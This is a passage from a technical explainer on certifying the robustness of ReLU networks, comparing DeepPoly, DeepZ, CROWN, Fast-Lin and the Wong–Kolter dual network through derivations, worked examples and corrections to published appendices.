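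Singh and colleagues found in their experiments for the DeepPoly paper that DeepZ and Fast-Lin certified the same percentage of images on a six-layer MNIST network at all six values of ε, although DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. Zonotopes cannot represent DeepPoly's region for an unstable ReLU because the region's lower and upper lines are not parallel. The range of t would then depend on z, whereas a noise symbol has a fixed range.

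Given these equalities, comparing DeepPoly with DeepZ on ReLU networks amounts to comparing the adaptive and parallel slopes. On a nine-layer MNIST network with ε = 0.01, DeepPoly certified 69% of the images and DeepZ 46%. The DeepPoly paper says that DeepPoly was always more precise on its benchmarks, but its own results include exceptions. On a large convolutional network trained for provable robustness, DeepZ certified 79% at ε = 0.2 and DeepPoly 78%. At ε = 0.3, DeepZ certified 37% and DeepPoly 43%. DeepZ was also five to ten times faster on that network, because its affine forms make better use of the sparse connections in convolutional layers.

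### What makes two programs disagree

When u = |l|, CROWN sets α to 1 and DeepPoly sets it to 0. In the example network, this choice decides whether the proof succeeds. With α = 0, v₅ and v₆ are at least 0, so v₇ is never negative and v₁₃ is at least 1, which is the true minimum. With α = 1, v₇ is only known to be at least v₃ + v₄ = 2v₁, so its interval becomes [−2, 3]. The next ReLU is then unstable, again with slope 1, and the lower bound on v₁₃ is −1.

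In the first layer, a tie occurs exactly when a neuron's pre-activation is zero at the centre of the box. This is rare in trained networks but common in hand-made examples with symmetric inputs and no biases. boundlab, a small library, follows neither printed rule and uses the tangent to the ReLU at the midpoint of [l, u] as the lower line. This tangent has the adaptive slope except at a tie, where the midpoint is at the ReLU's kink and the tangent is not unique.

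*ConstraintFlow* (2024), which presents a language for specifying and checking such analyses, restates DeepPoly's transformer with a different rule, setting the lower line to 0 for every unstable ReLU. This is sound, but it gives different bounds from the original whenever u exceeds |l| and the lower line is used.

The user can stop DeepPoly's back-substitution at any layer and insert the stored intervals there. In the example, stopping at v₅ and v₆ gives an upper bound of 4 on v₇ instead of 3. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested a limit on the number of steps on eight image classifiers and found that each additional step helped less. It counts the linear part and the ReLU part of a layer as separate steps, so a nine-layer network needs a limit of 18 to reproduce DeepPoly. Salman and colleagues note that the shortest possible pass leads to interval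 arithmetic. With the adaptive slope, this pass can give even looser bounds than interval arithmetic, because DeepPoly's stored interval for a ReLU output with α = 1 starts at l instead of 0.

A program may tighten l and u with another method before choosing the lines. RefineZono, the system in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, starts from DeepZ and tightens selected intervals with linear programs or with mixed-integer programs, which can represent each ReLU exactly. On a nine-layer MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, it certified 38% of the images, compared with 12% for DeepZ and 30% for DeepPoly, but it took 826 seconds per image, while the other two took a few seconds or less.

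Tighter intervals can also make an adaptive method's bound worse. Suppose the interval for z shrinks from [−3, 2] to [−1, 2], so the adaptive slope changes from 0 to 1. If the objective is the neuron's output a, its lower bound changes from 0 to the lower bound on z, which is −1 or less if z can reach −1.

**Rounding.** The proof of equality assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, so that the final bound still holds. If a coefficient's interval contains zero, its sign is uncertain, and DeepPoly uses the variable's stored range in place of either line. According to Singh and colleagues, Fast-Lin lacks this protection and can therefore certify a false claim. The resulting differences in the bounds are normally tiny, but near a tie, an error in the last digit can change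 α from 0 to 1, which may change the bound by as much as in the example.

**Skip connections.** The proof covers plain chains of layers. If a value feeds both the next layer and a later one, the order of substitution can change the bound. The formula in the DeepPoly paper replaces all the variables in an expression at once, whereas CROWN's version for general graphs adds up each variable's coefficients before replacing it. For example, suppose a = max(0, z) with z in [−2, 1], a later layer copies a into v, and the objective is to minimize a − v, which is always 0. Replacing v first gives a − a = 0. Replacing both at once turns a into its lower line, 0, and v into a, which leaves −a. The upper line for a then gives a bound of −1.

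**Other input sets.** DeepPoly's last substitution assumes a separate range for each input. One can enclose a Euclidean ball in a box, but the method then subtracts ε‖g₀‖₁ instead of ε‖g₀‖₂, which can be up to √784 = 28 times as large for a 784-pixel MNIST image. This is easy to avoid. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ends DeepPoly's back-substitution with the dual norm, which is CROWN's formula.

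Some input sets have no such formula. Singh and colleagues wanted to verify that a network recognised a handwritten 3 after a change of up to 0.001 in each pixel and a rotation by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images was too loose, so they divided the range into 220 half-degree steps, split each step into 300 finer slices to compute its box, and ran DeepPoly on every step's box. The proof took about eight minutes.

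## The Wong–Kolter dual network

CROWN and DeepPoly start by picking one lower line for each unstable ReLU, whereas Wong and Kolter start with the fixed-bounds LP, keep both lower sides of every triangle, and look for a dual feasible solution. The conditions on the multipliers link each layer only to its neighbours, so a single backward pass can satisfy them all. The pass leaves one free number for each unstable neuron, the lower slope α.

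### One multiplier for each constraint

Take valid bounds l and u as given, and let the input set be a box. Each constraint gets a multiplier:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ | a vector νᵢ, with entries of either sign |
| a ≥ 0 (unstable neurons) | μ ≥ 0 |
| a ≥ z (unstable neurons) | τ ≥ 0 |
| (u − l)a ≤ u(z − l) (unstable neurons) | λ ≥ 0 |

Stable neurons need only the first kind, because we can substitute a = z or a = 0 directly. Here λ denotes a multiplier, not the slope of DeepZ's strip.

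The Lagrangian is the objective plus every constraint times its multiplier:

```
L = c·zₖ + Σ νᵢ·(zᵢ − Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ)                       (i = 1, …, k)
         + Σ [ −μa + τ(z − a) + λ((u − l)a − uz + ul) ]    (unstable neurons)
```

At a feasible point the first sum is zero and the second is at most zero, so L is at most c·zₖ. Minimising L over all x in the box and all values of the z's and a's, including infeasible ones, therefore gives a lower bound on the LP's minimum, whatever the multipliers are.

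This minimum is often useless. L is linear in each z and each a, and nothing now restricts these variables, so the minimum is −∞ unless every one of their coefficients is zero. Write ν̂ᵢ for Wᵢ₊₁ᵀνᵢ₊₁, which collects what the next layer's multipliers contribute to the coefficients of aᵢ. Setting the coefficients to zero gives:

```
output layer      from zₖ:     νₖ = −c
unstable neuron   from a:      (u − l)λ − μ − τ = ν̂
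                  from z:      ν = uλ − τ
always on         from a = z:  ν = ν̂
always off        from z:      ν = 0
```

The terms left in L are the input term −ν̂₀·x and the constants, which are −νᵢ·bᵢ for each layer and ulλ for each unstable neuron. The minimum of the input term over the box is −ν̂₀·x₀ − ε‖ν̂₀‖₁. The dual of the fixed-bounds LP maximises the sum of this minimum and the constants, subject to the equations above. Wong and Kolter also assign multipliers to the sides of the input box, but these reduce to the positive and negative parts of ν̂₀ and give the same ‖ν̂₀‖₁ term.

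Wong and Kolter's appendix prints μ where the equation from z should have τ. This must be a slip, because μ is the multiplier of a ≥ 0, which does not contain z. The theorem still holds, but the slip would reverse the meaning of α. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which extends CROWN to search by splitting neurons, writes out the same Lagrangian and defines α with the multiplier of a ≥ z in the numerator.

### How the equations become a network

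Suppose the backward pass has reached an unstable neuron, so ν̂ is known. We need nonnegative λ, μ and τ such that (u − l)λ − (μ + τ) = ν̂. There are infinitely many choices, because raising (u − l)λ and μ + τ by the same amount changes nothing on the left. Wong and Kolter take the choice without any such surplus:

```
(u − l)λ = [ν̂]+        μ + τ = [ν̂]−
```

Here [v]+ is max(v, 0) and [v]− is max(−v, 0). A positive ν̂ puts weight only on the top edge of the triangle, and a negative ν̂ only on the lower sides.

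What remains open is how to divide [ν̂]− between the two lower sides. Let α be the share that falls on a ≥ z, so that α = τ/(μ + τ). Substituting τ = α[ν̂]− and λ = [ν̂]+/(u − l) into ν = uλ − τ completes the recursion:

```
νₖ = −c

for i = k−1, …, 1
      ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ νᵢ₊₁
      and, for each neuron in layer i,
      ν = ν̂                              if l ≥ 0
      ν = 0                              if u ≤ 0
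      ν = u/(u − l)·[ν̂]+ − α[ν̂]−         if l < 0 < u

ν̂₀ = W₁ᵀ ν₁
```

This is the dual network of Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1, which states the dual problem as a maximisation over the α's alone, each between 0 and 1.

The ratio describes how the dual weights the triangle's two lower sides, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Adding 1 − α times the first inequality to α times the second gives a ≥ αz, the lower line of slope α. The slope is 0 when all the weight is on a ≥ 0, 1 when it is all on a ≥ z, and in between when the weight is divided. The dual solution therefore keeps both lower sides available but uses only one weighted combination of them for each objective, and up to sign its ν's are CROWN's coefficients.

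Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient of c·zₖ in almost the same way. It starts from c, multiplies by the transposed weight matrices, and multiplies by 1 at a neuron that is on and by 0 at one that is off. If no neuron is unstable, −ν equals this gradient. At an unstable neuron, the dual network instead multiplies by a fraction, which is u/(u − l) if ν̂ is positive and α if it is negative. Wong and Kolter compare this to a leaky ReLU, an activation function that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

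### The step that lets only one side carry weight

Wong and Kolter justify the choice without surplus by complementary slackness, the rule that, at a pair of optimal primal and dual solutions, a constraint can have a positive multiplier only if it holds with equality. If λ and μ + τ were both positive, the optimal point (z, a) would have to lie on both the top edge and a lower side. According to their appendix, this cannot happen because z would then leave [l, u].

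The argument does not account for the triangle's corners. The top edge meets the side a = 0 at (l, 0) and the side a = z at (u, u), so both sides meeting at a corner can have nonzero multipliers when z is exactly l or exactly u. The top-edge constraint and a ≥ 0 together imply z ≥ l, so a surplus in λ and μ acts as a multiplier on z ≥ l. Similarly, the top-edge constraint and a ≥ z imply z ≤ u, so a surplus in λ and τ acts as a multiplier on z ≤ u.

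The recursion never uses those two constraints. This makes no difference if l and u are implied bounds, but if someone supplies tighter ones, the largest J may be less than the LP's minimum, so Theorem 1 is exact only for implied bounds. J is a lower bound in either case, because for every α between 0 and 1 the recursion produces nonnegative λ, μ and τ that satisfy all the equations, which is all that dual feasibility requires.

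Complementary slackness also applies to the two lower sides. They meet only at (0, 0), so an optimal dual solution can split a neuron's weight between them only if the LP's optimal point has z = a = 0 for that neuron. Wong and Kolter expected such cases to be relatively rare.

The rule assumes that the best multipliers reach the minimum of the relaxed program. They always do for a linear program with a finite minimum. If the input set is a Euclidean ball, the program is convex but not linear, and the usual guarantee, Slater's condition, requires a point that satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly. Such a point may not exist for the general convex relaxations that Salman and colleagues study. Their example is a neuron with zero weights and a bias of −1, whose supplied bounds are −1 and 1. Its z is always −1, where the upper and lower limits on a coincide. They prove that the best multipliers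 still reach the minimum if the functions bounding each activation have limited steepness.

Liu and colleagues derive the recursion without complementary slackness. They treat the layers as the steps of a dynamic program, which solves a problem backwards from its last step. Starting at the output, they carry a linear function of the current layer back through the network, choosing a line at each unstable neuron as CROWN does. This proves that the bound is valid without having to deal with the corners, but it does not show that the best α's solve the LP.

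### The terms of the objective

With the multipliers in place, the dual objective is

```
J = − Σ νᵢ·bᵢ − ν̂₀·x₀ − ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ + Σ l[ν]+
        (i = 1, …, k)               (unstable neurons)
```

The first two terms together equal the value of c·zₖ that a linear network produces at the centre of the box. This network replaces each ReLU with multiplication by the slope that the backward pass used for it.

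The third term subtracts the worst effect of the perturbation, as in CROWN's closing formula. In training, this term penalizes the network's sensitivity to individual pixels. Wong and Kolter say this penalty led their networks to learn sparse convolutional filters, some of which were entirely zero.

The last term lowers the bound to account for the relaxation. It comes from the constants ulλ, which equal ul/(u − l)·[ν̂]+ and simplify to l[ν]+. Since l is negative, every unstable neuron with a positive ν̂ lowers the bound. For example, if a neuron has l = −3 and u = 1, the top edge of its relaxation has slope 1/4 and height 3/4 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If ν̂ = 2, then ν = 0.5 and the term is −1.5, twice the gap in magnitude. If ν̂ = −2, the bound uses the lower line, which passes through the origin, so the term is 0.

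A neuron with ν̂ below zero therefore adds no constant of its own for any α. But α still affects the bound through the ν that the neuron passes down, which changes the bias terms, the sensitivity to the input, and the signs and sizes of the multipliers in earlier layers.

### Fixing the slope

J is a valid bound for every α, and maximising over all the α's gives the best bound. This problem is not convex because computing ν̂₀ multiplies α's from different layers together, although the dual was a linear program before the equations were solved for ν.

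*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) criticises this replacement of a constrained convex problem with an unconstrained nonconvex one. Its dual leaves ν and ν̂ as independent variables and adds a penalty for any mismatch between ν̂ᵢ and Wᵢ₊₁ᵀνᵢ₊₁, calculated from the range of each a. The problem stays convex, any values of the variables give a valid bound, and the optimum equals that of the dual of Ehlers's LP.

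Wong and Kolter avoid the maximisation by setting α = u/(u − l), the parallel slope. An unstable neuron then has ν = u/(u − l)·ν̂ whatever the sign of ν̂, so the step through a whole layer is

```
νᵢ = Dᵢ ν̂ᵢ
```

where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1 or u/(u − l). The entire backward pass is now linear in c, which brings the same saving in matrix products as in Fast-Lin. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) notes that Fast-Lin's objective is the same as the dual one.

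Wong and Kolter offer a second reason in their appendix, which calls u/(u − l) the largest α that does not increase the bound. Here "the bound" means an upper bound on the penalty that one neuron contributes. The exact contribution for given ν and ν̂ is the minimum of νz − ν̂a over the triangle. A linear function on a triangle takes its minimum at a corner, so the contribution is

```
min( 0,  lν,  u(ν − ν̂) )
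```

which is Dvijotham and colleagues' formula with the signs changed for a minimisation. For a negative ν̂, put ν = αν̂. The second and third entries are then αlν̂ and −(1 − α)uν̂, and neither is negative for any α between 0 and 1. The contribution is zero throughout that range, so the argument does not single out the parallel slope.

The formula does single out u/(u − l) when ν̂ is positive. In that case, the second and third entries are equal at ν = u/(u − l)·ν̂. Moving ν in either direction from there raises one of them, so this choice minimizes the neuron's own penalty.

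Using the parallel slope for negative ν̂ has the advantage of keeping the pass linear. This slope lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it puts weight on both lower sides whenever ν̂ is negative. By complementary slackness, the resulting dual solution can be optimal only if the LP's optimal point has z = 0 at every such neuron.

The solution is still a useful starting point for methods that improve on it. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) converts it into multipliers for a dual derived in another way, shows that these give the same bound, and starts its optimisation from them.

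### Computing the hidden bounds

Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 uses J to compute l and u layer by layer, as CROWN does with its own bound. It stores the matrix products from the previous layer and extends them by one factor, instead of starting a new backward pass at each layer.

In the form below, each row corresponds to a neuron in the current layer, and |G| is the vector of the sums of the absolute values in each row of G. This form merges the bias terms into m, while the published version stores them separately for each layer.

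```
start     G = W₁,   m = W₁x₀ + b₁
          l₁ = m − ε|G|,   u₁ = m + ε|G|

for i = 1, …, k−1
          form Dᵢ from lᵢ and uᵢ
          P = Wᵢ₊₁Dᵢ
          Nⱼ ← P Nⱼ                for every j < i
          Nᵢ = the columns of P for the unstable neurons of layer i
          G ← P G,   m ← P m + bᵢ₊₁

          lᵢ₊₁ = m − ε|G| + Σ [−Nⱼ]+ lⱼ      (sum over j = 1, …, i)
          uᵢ₊₁ = m + ε|G| − Σ [Nⱼ]+ lⱼ
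```

In the sums, lⱼ contains only the unstable neurons of layer j. The matrix G and the vector m describe the linear network, where m is its value at the centre of the box. Each Nⱼ records how strongly the unstable neurons of layer j affect the current layer, which determines how much their top edges contribute to the bound.

In the DeepPoly example network, the first two ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so their slopes are 1/2. For v₇, the sum of their outputs, the algorithm computes m = 0, a row (1, 0) in G and a row (0.5, 0.5) in N₁. With ε = 1, the lower bound is 0 − 1 = −1, because no entry of N₁ is negative. The upper bound is 0 + 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 3. DeepZ gives the same interval.

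Two kinds of matrix dominate the computation. G has one column for each input coordinate, or 784 for an MNIST image. Computing it amounts to passing an identity matrix through the network. The matrices Nⱼ have one column for each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter called this "the poorest-scaling aspect of our approach" and judged it completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized images. They suggested narrow layers near the input or random projections as possible remedies.

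The number of unstable neurons affects both the running time and the tightness of the bound. In the MNIST network that Wong and Kolter trained for robustness, only a small share of the neurons in each hidden layer was unstable on a typical image. Most of the other neurons in the first and third layers were always off.

### A bound to train against

Ordinary training lowers a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are on each example. Robust training would ideally lower the largest loss anywhere in the box around the example, but computing that maximum is as hard as verification. Wong and Kolter instead lower an upper bound on it, computed from J.

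For an example with label y, Wong and Kolter evaluate J once for each class j, with c chosen so that c·zₖ is the score of y minus the score of j. The negative of J is then an upper bound on the lead of class j over y inside the box. They pass these bounds to the loss function in place of the scores. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores and increases when another class's score rises relative to that of the correct class. The result is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, even though different classes may reach their largest leads at different inputs.

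This works as a training objective because J is differentiable except at isolated kinks. Every step in computing J is a matrix product, an absolute value, a maximum or a division, so standard software can compute the gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient also passes through l and u, so training can improve the bound by narrowing the intervals as well as by changing the final scores.

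J is also differentiable in ε, so Wong and Kolter could find the largest certifiable ε for an image with Newton's method, which uses derivatives to find where a function crosses zero. The search took five or six steps.

Training was still slow. The MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Some runs failed to converge when they started at the full perturbation size of ε = 0.1, but all the random initializations that had failed converged when ε started at 0.05 and increased over the first half of training. The resulting convolutional network's MNIST test error was provably at most 5.82% under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The only other such bound at the time was 35%.

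For some years, usually only networks trained against a bound of this kind had reasonable verified accuracy. *Beta-CROWN* later obtained non-trivial verified accuracy on relatively large networks that had not been trained for verification. It adds a multiplier β to the dual network for each neuron that the search fixes as on or off. A neuron fixed on (z ≥ 0) passes down ν̂ + β instead of ν̂, and one fixed off (z ≤ 0) passes down −β instead of 0.

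## Why a CROWN bound is a feasible dual solution

The backward passes of CROWN and of Wong and Kolter produce the same vectors up to sign. Every CROWN bound is therefore the value of a feasible dual solution of the fixed-bounds LP, so it never exceeds the LP's minimum. If l and u satisfy a further condition, the CROWN bound equals the minimum of the one-line LP, which keeps only the lines that CROWN used.

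### The dictionary

The table uses the symbols of the two earlier derivations.

| Quantity | CROWN | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|
| coefficient of a post-activation a | h | −ν̂ |
| coefficient of a pre-activation z | g | −ν |
| coefficients of the input x | g₀ | −ν̂₀ |
| constant from the biases of layer i | gᵢ·bᵢ | −νᵢ·bᵢ |
| constant from an unstable neuron | −h·u·l/(u − l) if h < 0, otherwise 0 | l[ν]+ |
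| worst effect of the perturbation (box) | −ε‖g₀‖₁ | −ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ |

The first three rows follow by induction from the output, where g = c and ν = −c. If g = −ν at layer i, multiplying both sides by Wᵢᵀ gives h = −ν̂ at the outputs of layer i − 1. The two methods treat stable neurons the same way.

If h is non-negative at an unstable neuron, ν̂ is zero or negative, and both methods multiply by α. If h is negative, ν̂ is positive, and both multiply by u/(u − l). In both cases g = −ν again, so the induction continues down to the input.

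The constants in the two bounds are also equal. If a neuron's h is negative, its g is h·u/(u − l), so CROWN's constant −h·u·l/(u − l) equals −l·g = l·ν. Since ν is positive here, this is the dual's constant, l[ν]+. If h is non-negative, then ν is at most 0 and both constants are 0.

The minus signs come only from the sign convention in the Lagrangian. Wong and Kolter multiply z − Wa − b by ν. Multiplying Wa + b − z by ν instead would make ν equal to g.

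### Checking dual feasibility line by line

For an unstable neuron with CROWN coefficient h, the following multipliers on a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the top edge meet the conditions for dual feasibility:

```
h ≥ 0      μ = (1 − α)h      τ = αh      λ = 0
h < 0      μ = 0             τ = 0       λ = −h/(u − l)
```

| Requirement | If h ≥ 0 | If h < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (u − l)λ − μ − τ = ν̂ | −(1 − α)h − αh = −h | −h |
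| uλ − τ = ν | −αh = −g | −h·u/(u − l) = −g |
| μ, τ and λ are non-negative | yes, since α is between 0 and 1 | yes, since −h and u − l are positive |

Both equations hold because ν̂ = −h and ν = −g in the dictionary. The equations for the output layer and for stable neurons hold because the two recursions are identical there. So all the equations hold for any mixture of slopes, including a different α for every neuron.

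The slope's range matters only in the last row. If h is positive, a slope above 1 makes μ negative, and a slope below 0 makes τ negative.

To find the value of this solution, substitute the dictionary into J:

```
J = g₀·x₀ − ε‖g₀‖₁ + Σ gᵢ·bᵢ + Σ ulλ
                  (i = 1, …, k)   (unstable neurons)
```

The last two sums add up to CROWN's constant d₀, so J is the CROWN bound.

If we keep track of what each step of the backward pass discards, we get an identity instead of an inequality. At every point that satisfies the LP's equations,

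```
c·zₖ = g₀·x + d₀ + Σ [ μa + τ(a − z) + λ(u(z − l) − (u − l)a) ]
                   (unstable neurons)
```

Inside the triangles, no term in the sum is negative. The identity therefore divides the looseness at a given input among the individual neurons.

For example, in the two-input network of Marzari and colleagues, the CROWN bound with α = 0 is −42, which the final linear function reaches at the corner x = (2, 3) of the input box. The network outputs −12 there, so the difference is 30. The neuron with bounds [−10, 18] accounts for 16.5 of it, because its output is 6, its lower line is 0, and this gap is multiplied by μ = 2.75. The neuron with bounds [−36, 28] accounts for the other 13.5 through its upper line. The remaining unstable neuron also uses its upper line but adds nothing to the difference, because its input equals its upper bound u, where the line meets the ReLU.

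### The greedy dual algorithm

Salman and colleagues put the methods into one framework by letting the dual recursion take any pair of lines that enclose the activation function. They write μ for ν and λ for ν̂. In the notation used here, their algorithm is

```
νₖ = −c
ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ νᵢ₊₁
ν  = (upper slope)·[ν̂]+ − (lower slope)·[ν̂]−
```

Each neuron contributes the constant

```
−(upper intercept)·[ν̂]+ + (lower intercept)·[ν̂]−
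```

The formula in the appendix of Salman and colleagues has a plus sign in front of the upper intercept. This must be an error, because their Lagrangian gives a minus sign. For a ReLU, the upper intercept is −ul/(u − l), which is positive. With the plus sign, the intercept would raise the bound where it should lower it, and the result could exceed the true minimum.

The algorithm is greedy because it chooses ν one layer at a time. Salman and colleagues minimise the Lagrangian over points with l ≤ z ≤ u, so the coefficient of z does not have to be zero. If ν differs from the value in the recursion by q, the neuron adds the minimum of qz over [l, u] to the dual value. For an unstable neuron, this minimum is ql if q is positive and qu if q is negative, and both are below zero. The neuron's own term is therefore largest when q = 0, which gives the recursion. But ν also determines the coefficients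 in all the earlier layers, and the greedy choice does not account for that effect, so Salman and colleagues call the solution "suboptimal".

A nonzero q is a multiplier on an interval constraint. If q = 0 everywhere, l and u affect the bound only through the lines and through which neurons are classified as stable.

The top edge of the triangle serves as the upper line in all of the following cases. The methods differ only in the lower slope at unstable neurons:

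| Lower slope | What the greedy algorithm becomes |
|---|---|
| any α between 0 and 1 | the dual network of Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 |
| α = u/(u − l) | their Algorithm 1, and Fast-Lin |
| α = 1 if u > \|l\|, α = 0 if \|l\| > u | CROWN with its adaptive slope |

By the equalities proved earlier, DeepZ gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly gives the same bounds as CROWN. Salman and colleagues add that Neurify, a verifier that combines linear bounds with a search over smaller subproblems, uses the same ReLU relaxation as Fast-Lin and computes the same bounds before its search begins.

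The dual also has feasible solutions outside this family. Interval arithmetic replaces the top edge with the horizontal line a ≤ u. Adding u times a ≥ z to the triangle's top-edge constraint gives −la ≤ −lu, which is the same bound. This derivation puts positive weight on both the top edge and a lower side, which Wong and Kolter's recursion never does at a single neuron.

### The best bound that the chosen lines allow

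Dual feasibility leaves open how much a linear-programming solver could gain. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, settled this for the one-line LP. In their formulation, the constraints on each unstable neuron are

```
αz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)        l ≤ z ≤ u
```

Stable neurons keep their exact equations and also have interval constraints. *Fastened CROWN* proves in Theorem 1 that the CROWN bound is the LP's minimum if the LP has the same lines as CROWN and a condition called self-consistency holds, so a solver would return the same number as the backward pass.

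The CROWN bound holds at every feasible point, because each step of the pass uses a constraint of this LP. To prove that it is the minimum, we need one feasible point that attains it. A forward pass constructs such a point:

```
x = an allowed input at which g₀·x is smallest

for i = 1, …, k−1
      zᵢ = Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ
      and, for each neuron in layer i,
      a = z                      if l ≥ 0
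      a = 0                      if u ≤ 0
      a = αz                     if l < 0 < u and h ≥ 0
      a = u(z − l)/(u − l)       if l < 0 < u and h < 0

zₖ = Wₖ aₖ₋₁ + bₖ
```

Here h is the coefficient from the backward pass, so each neuron's output lies on the line that pass used for it. Every inequality in the pass is therefore an equality at this point, which gives c·zₖ = g₀·x + d₀. The choice of x makes this value the CROWN bound.

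For the point to be feasible, a neuron that lies on one of its lines must also be on the correct side of the other. The height of the upper line above the lower line is a linear function of z. It equals −αl at z = l and (1 − α)u at z = u. Neither value is negative, so the upper line never falls below the lower one on [l, u], though the lines may cross outside that interval. The point is therefore feasible if the forward pass keeps every z between its l and u, which the interval constraints already require.

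In the example with α = 0, the forward pass starts at x = (2, 3):

| | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the network | (7, 6) | (7, 6) | (16, 20) | (16, 20) | −12 |
| the forward pass along the lines | (7, 6) | (7, 0) | (28, 14) | (28, 14) | −42 |

All four pre-activations in the second row are within their intervals, so −42 is the minimum of the one-line LP. The triangle LP excludes this point because the second neuron in layer 1 has z = 6 and a = 0, which violates a ≥ z. By the identity above, a point can reach −42 only if x = (2, 3) and every unstable neuron lies on the line that the pass used, so no other point of the triangle LP reaches it. The minimum of the fixed-bounds LP is therefore above −42.

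The proof constructs the optimal point, so it does not need strong duality. It also works for any norm ball, although Lyu and colleagues point out that the program is strictly linear only if the input set is a polyhedron. They conclude that running a solver on the one-line LP is unnecessary. In their experiments, they gave the solver two lower lines for each unstable ReLU, so it could improve on CROWN.

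### Self-consistency and implied bounds

Each backward pass for a hidden neuron's l or u needs a line at every unstable neuron it crosses. Lyu and colleagues call the computation self-consistent if all passes, including the final one, use the same pair of lines for the same neuron. The original CROWN satisfies this condition because its rule fixes a neuron's lines as soon as l and u are known.

Under self-consistency, the other constraints of the one-line LP imply l ≤ z ≤ u, so the interval constraints remove nothing from the feasible set. A backward pass through the earlier layers computes a neuron's l using only the lines in those layers. If the one-line LP contains the same lines, every point that satisfies its constraints on the earlier layers has z ≥ l. The same argument gives z ≤ u.

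This also completes the optimality proof. The forward pass begins in layer 1, where l and u are exact. If the constructed point satisfies the constraints on layers 1 to i − 1, the implied bounds guarantee that each z in layer i lies in its interval. Its lower line is therefore no higher than its upper line at z, so the point also satisfies the constraints on layer i, and so on up to the output.

The argument uses only that the lines imply l and u, so it also covers some cases that are not literally self-consistent. In the example, the bounds came from interval arithmetic. With α = 0, the lines also imply these bounds, because they keep each a between 0 and u, as interval arithmetic assumes.

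### When the bounds come from elsewhere

Changing α to 1 for the neuron with bounds [−10, 18] breaks this arrangement. The relaxed output of that neuron can now be as low as −10, which interval arithmetic does not allow. The CROWN bound falls to −66, and the forward pass that attains it starts at x = (2, −1):

| | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the forward pass along the lines | (4.67, −10) | (38.67, −0.67) | (32.67, −0.67) | −66 |
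| an optimal point with the interval constraints | (3.5, −7) | (28, 0) | (28, 0) | −56 |

Both inputs to layer 2 are outside their intervals, [−36, 28] and [0, 32]. With the interval constraints, the one-line LP has a minimum of −56, so the CROWN bound of −66 is 10 below it.

The missing 10 comes from constraints that CROWN never uses. At the inputs of layer 2, the backward pass has coefficients (−0.875, 1) and constant −31.5. Substituting the first neuron's upper limit of 28 and the second's lower limit of 0 gives −24.5 − 31.5 = −56. This corresponds to a multiplier of 0.875 on the first neuron's constraint z ≤ 28 and a multiplier of 1 on the second's constraint z ≥ 0. CROWN instead continues back to the input with a slope poorly suited to this objective.

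The bound of −66 is still valid and is the value of a dual feasible solution, but it is not the best bound available from the lines and intervals together.

The triangle LP is less sensitive than the one-line LP to the source of l and u. Every line in a backward pass follows from the triangle's constraints, so the triangle LP already implies any l or u that comes from such a pass, whatever slopes the pass used. It also implies the bounds from interval arithmetic, because the triangle keeps a between 0 and u. The interval constraints can matter for this LP only if l and u are tighter than the bounds from these methods, as bounds from an exact solver may be.

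### When different neurons use different lines

Self-consistency can also fail when every bound comes from a CROWN pass. Take the earlier neuron with l = −3 and u = 1, for which the objectives a and a − z needed different lower slopes. Suppose the next layer contains two neurons, with inputs p = a and q = a − z. The network adds their outputs, which gives |z|, whose minimum is 0.

With slope 0 for p and slope 1 for q, both lower bounds are 0, which is exact, but no single slope gives both bounds.

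Now compare two ways of bounding the output:

- With slope 0 in every pass, q has the bounds [−1, 3] and is unstable. Its own lower line is then 0, and the output bound is 0.
- If q alone uses slope 1 for its bounds, it has the bounds [0, 3] and is always on. The final pass must then bound a + (a − z) = 2a − z. If this pass still uses slope 0 for a, it obtains −z, and the output bound falls to −1.

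The better bound on q makes the result worse. In the second case, the forward pass sets z = 1 and a = 0, which gives q = −1 and violates q ≥ 0. If the LP included the interval constraint on q, its minimum would be 0.

Lyu and colleagues also found in general that tighter lines sometimes lead to looser bounds. A lower line is tighter here than another if it lies above it throughout the interior of [l, u] while staying at or below the ReLU. In the example, treating q as always on replaces its lower line of slope 0 with the exact line, which is tighter on [0, 3].

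Their Theorem 2 rules this out for self-consistent computations. Tighter lines shrink the feasible set of the one-line LP, so its minimum, which equals the CROWN bound by Theorem 1, cannot decrease. The theorem gives no ranking of the lower slopes of an unstable ReLU, because none of those lines is tighter than another in this sense.

A proof in the *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* shows where implied bounds enter the argument. It covers a method that needs less computation, going back only one layer at a time and using lines of non-negative slope. Let U(x) be the linear function that bounds a neuron's z from above. If the next layer uses the neuron's upper line, raising the left end of that line lowers the next lower bound at x in proportion to u − U(x). This difference is never negative because u is the maximum of U over the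 allowed inputs, so a looser line cannot help. If a smaller u came from another method, U(x) could exceed u at some inputs, and the looser line would raise the lower bound there.

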